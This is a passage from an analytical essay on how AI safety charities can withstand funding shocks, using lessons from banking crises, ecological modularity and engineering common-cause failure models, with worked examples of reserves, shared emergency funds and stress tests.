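A buffer can reassure people as well as pay bills. As the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains, capital reassures a bank's depositors and creditors that unexpected losses won't endanger their savings or stop the bank from lending. A charity's reserve might similarly reassure a researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job.

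But a reserve is little use if other people can take it. *Arbitrage* reports that LTCM still had about $4 billion available at the end of August 1998, including a largely unused credit line, and needed only $2.1 billion to finance its positions. Demands for collateral brought it close to default within weeks. A charity faces no such demands, but if it received much of its income from one donor over the past two years, it should count part of its reserve as money a court might reclaim if that donor went bankrupt.

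A six-month reserve for all the work that Manifund's eight funders supported in 2025 would cost about $283 million, half of what they gave. The groups would pay this only once and would earn interest on it, but they would have to postpone half a year's work to build it.

### Emergency funding

Central banks lend to banks that are sound but short of cash. Since they can create the money they lend, they don't run short themselves in a crisis. They can also calm a whole market. Even after LTCM's rescue, traders feared that the new owners would sell its holdings suddenly. According to *Arbitrage*, confidence began to return when the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, made an unscheduled cut in interest rates on 15 October 1998.

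No altruistic donor can create money. After FTX failed, its grantees could turn to Nonlinear for small emergency grants, or to Open Philanthropy, which had just lowered its spending plans because share prices had fallen. An emergency fund for AI safety would need to hold cash before a crisis began, preferably from donors who don't own AI shares.

A shared fund can be much smaller than separate reserves, but only if groups get into trouble at different times. Suppose 30 groups each spend $2 million a year, and each wants to be able to replace half its income for six months. Separate reserves would total $15 million. If no more than three groups ever need help at once, a shared fund of $1.5 million is enough. But if one donor's failure hits all 30, the fund needs the full $15 million.

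The advantage of a shared fund in a joint crisis is that its managers can choose where the money goes. They would need to agree on the rules in advance, since a group with two months of cash can't wait four months for a decision. Groups that expect a rescue may save less. The fund could discourage this by matching each group's own reserve, though that would give the least help to the groups with the least money.

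### Compartments and diversity

Haldane and May's case for dividing up the financial system comes from ecology. In 1972 May showed that a large random collection of species becomes unstable once

mα² > 1,

where m is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength. With a strength of 0.5, the limit is four links per species. Real food webs are not random, and there is tentative evidence that some survive because they consist of loosely connected compartments.

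Haldane and May want regulators to encourage the same structure, which they call *modularity*, so that a failure in one part of the system can't spread to the rest. Their example is the Volcker rule, an American proposal to keep banks' riskiest trading separate from their ordinary business. They also want more diversity among banks. Before 2008, banks trying to spread their own risks came to hold similar assets, borrow from similar sources and use similar risk models.

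*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that diversification makes each institution less likely to fail but makes a systemic crisis more likely. If institutions failing together does more harm than the same number failing separately, full diversification is no longer best. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) reaches a similar result and suggests that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

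Haldane and May illustrate the problem with N banks and N unrelated assets. Each asset has a probability e of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, all of them fail with probability e^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, they can only fail together, with probability

(Ne)^N / N!.

This is exact if each asset is equally likely to end up at any value from zero to its full price, a bank fails when its holdings fall below a fraction e of their full price, and Ne is at most 1. The results for five banks and a 10% risk are as follows.

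| | Each bank holds a different asset | Every bank holds all five assets |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 0.026% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 0.026% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.0013 |

Holding the same assets makes total collapse 26 times more likely, which is the result Haldane and May emphasise, but it also makes each bank 384 times less likely to fail. Holding different assets is better only if losing all five banks does at least as much extra harm as about 2,000 single failures. If each asset's risk is 20%, that figure drops to about 120. The case for variety is therefore strongest when each bet is risky and losing all of them would be a disaster, as with the last few safeguards against an AI catastrophe, and much weaker for five training courses.

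The real-world evidence is thin. Haldane and May note that the five largest banks had become more concentrated than the five largest hedge funds and got into more trouble, but banks and hedge funds differ in many other ways. In Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson compared basing policy on such simple models to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a jumbo jet.

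### Separate finances, boards and names

AI safety groups could build compartments by separating their legal entities, their boards and their names. Each protects against a different kind of trouble.

A separate legal entity limits who can claim a group's money. At Effective Ventures, for example, several organisations shared the charities that faced the demand to return FTX's gifts. Separate boards limit the damage when a leader resigns or is disgraced, because someone with senior positions at four organisations could leave all four in difficulty at once. They also make it easier for one group to criticise another.

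Chou and colleagues' experiments on trust suggest that separate names should help too, but the groups must actually be separate. If a journalist discovers that two supposedly independent groups share a donor and directors, the different names will look like an attempt to hide this. Groups should therefore publish any links they keep.

Separation would be expensive for small groups. Suppose five groups with budgets of $1 million each share a host that charges 8% of their income, or $400,000 in total, to handle their payroll and accounting. If each group instead spent $150,000 on its own administration, the total would be $750,000. The extra $350,000 is 7% of their combined budget, enough to employ several researchers.

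### Estimating joint failure with little data

A donor deciding whether separation is worth 7% of a budget needs to estimate how often groups would fail together. Engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and sensors, which rarely fail at all. One of their simplest methods is the *beta-factor* model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

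Let p be the probability that one project fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause always stops every project. For small p, the probability that n projects all fail is then approximately

[(1 − β)p]^n + βp.

If two projects each have a 1% chance of failing, and a tenth of each project's failures come from a shared cause that makes both fail, the probability that both fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.11%. If their failures were independent, the probability would be 0.01%.

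The second term doesn't contain n, so adding projects soon stops helping. For projects with a 20% chance of failure, the approximation gives these results.

| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two projects both fail | Five projects all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 8.0% | 6.0% |

With five projects, raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the risk of losing all of them. A donor who can't estimate β precisely can still check whether any plausible value would change their decision.

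A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests the method for cases where data are limited or a simple approach is enough. Nuclear plants usually use more detailed models, because this one ignores causes that stop some components and spare others. It therefore can't represent a scandal that ruins three groups out of five.

Engineers often choose β with a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist by Humphreys that scores eight features of a system, including the separation and similarity of its parts, the training of its operators and the quality of its procedures. A system with the worst score on every feature gets a β of 0.30, and one with the best score on every feature gets 0.001. Improving the worst system's separation score to the best possible, and changing nothing else, lowers β only to 0.25. The weights are expert judgements about industrial equipment,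 so donors shouldn't copy them. But two AI safety groups could similarly keep separate bank accounts and still share most of their risks.

For AI safety, a checklist could record whether two groups share a main donor, legal host, director, public label or assumption about how fast AI will advance.

Systems with different designs can also share a part that is easy to overlook. The NRC describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing that seals the pumps failed in two kinds of backup pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine. Similarly, a research group and a campaign group may do very different work but use the same accountant.

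### Stress tests of banks and hedge funds

A *stress test* calculates what would survive a specified bad event. In early 2009, when investors were unsure which American banks were solvent, regulators tested the 19 largest at the same time against a recession worse than the one they expected. Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, called this simultaneous review unprecedented. Testing the banks together mattered because a bank that plans to sell assets or raise money in a crisis may find all the others trying to do the same.

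The regulators could also act on the results. According to GAO, the test was part of a programme through which the government could supply capital to banks that failed to raise it privately. By November the ten banks that needed more capital had added over $77 billion of common equity, and the Federal Reserve (2009) credited the test with helping to restore public confidence. But the Federal Reserve was judging its own work, and share prices were recovering over the same months, so the test's effect is hard to measure.

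Later stress tests show how much the results depend on the scenario. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that 32 large banks could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses and keep lending, with their main capital ratio falling from 12.8% to 11.2%. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributed this result to the interest rates in the scenario rather than to safer loans.

LTCM acted on its stress tests, buying a form of insurance against an Italian default and setting aside money in case lenders demanded more collateral. But none of its scenarios included a rush by its imitators to sell the same assets. A stress test of AI safety groups should therefore include how other groups and donors would respond to the shock.

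### Five organisations and three shocks

Five invented organisations with equal budgets can show how such a test might work. Each can cut its spending by a quarter and still do its main work, so it needs nine months of its usual spending to get through a year. It also needs someone who can still use what it produces.

In the first scenario, the main funder stops paying. In the second, a donor linked to the movement commits fraud. The policy and training groups, which use the movement's name, lose half their income, and the other three groups lose a tenth. Officials also refuse to meet the policy group. In the third scenario, AI progress speeds up so much that work finished more than a year from now will be too late. The research group's project needs three more years, and the next trainees graduate in two.

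| Organisation | Income from main funder | Reserve (months) | Functions if funder fails? | After scandal? | If AI speeds up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 80% | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluation | 50% | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy | 70% | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Training | 90% | 2 | No | No | No |
| Journalism | 20% | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Still functioning** | | | **2** | **3** | **3** |

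When the main funder fails, for example, the research group keeps a fifth of its income, enough for 2.4 months. Its reserve brings the total to 6.4 months, leaving it 2.6 months short. The policy group is 2.4 months short, and the training group is 5.8 months short.

Now suppose the evaluation group's other donors try to help by taking half of what they give it, three months' worth, and splitting the money equally between research and policy. Research then has 7.9 months, policy 8.1 and evaluation 8. All three fall short of nine, so only the journalists survive. Spreading emergency money evenly can therefore waste all of it. Here, two organisations would have survived if the donors had changed nothing or had given all the money to the research group.

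The next table shows how many organisations would still function if they had prepared in one of four ways, assuming other donors don't change what they give.

| Preparation | Funder fails | Scandal | AI speeds up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Everyone holds at least six months' reserve | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 months of one group's spending |
| Shared emergency fund | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 months of one group's spending |
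| Policy and training groups stop using the movement's name | 2 | 5 | 3 | Lost recognition |
| Research group adds a six-month project | 2 | 3 | 4 | Less long-term research |

The emergency fund does better than larger reserves at less than half the cost, because its managers can send money to the groups that are short of it. This assumes they know each group's accounts and can act quickly. No amount of cash helps when AI progress speeds up, because the groups that fail then lack time rather than money.

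A real stress test would need figures that groups may not want to publish. A bad result could frighten recruits and donors, especially if nobody had money ready to fix the problem, as the US government had for banks in 2009. A funder could instead collect the figures privately and publish only how many groups would survive.

### When protection costs too much

Holding reserves loses the most value when AI is advancing fast. Suppose safety work does a fifth less good for each year it is delayed, and savings earn 4% interest. Holding $1 million for a year then loses about $170,000 worth of work. Suppose also that the reserve would save a group from a shock that would otherwise close it and destroy $3 million worth of work. The reserve is then worth holding only if the annual chance of such a shock is above about 5.6%. The movement's record is too short to show whether the chance is higher or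 lower than that.

Separation also makes it harder for groups to learn from each other. Suppose two evaluators work independently and each misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time, so both miss it 4% of the time. If they shared their methods, each might miss it 10% of the time, but they would make more of the same mistakes. By the beta-factor formula, sharing makes it less likely that both miss the fault as long as less than about 36% of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause. Groups that share methods could keep this fraction down by running their tests separately.

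Seeking variety can lead donors to fund worse projects. Lower correlation is worth some loss of quality when one success would be enough. But a grantmaker who knows machine learning well may be a poor judge of religious outreach or trade law, and could easily give up more quality than intended. Applicants would also learn to describe ordinary projects as unusual. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different kinds of equipment for the same job because the added complexity leads to maintenance mistakes.

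Protective rules can make organisations more alike. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?* (Zhou, 2010) presents a model in which a capital requirement leads each institution to take less risk but strengthens the links across the system. If every AI safety group had to pass the same stress test, they might all prepare for the same shocks, keep their reserves in the same bank and be equally unprepared for any shock the test left out. A funder could reduce this danger by asking each group to add a scenario of its own.
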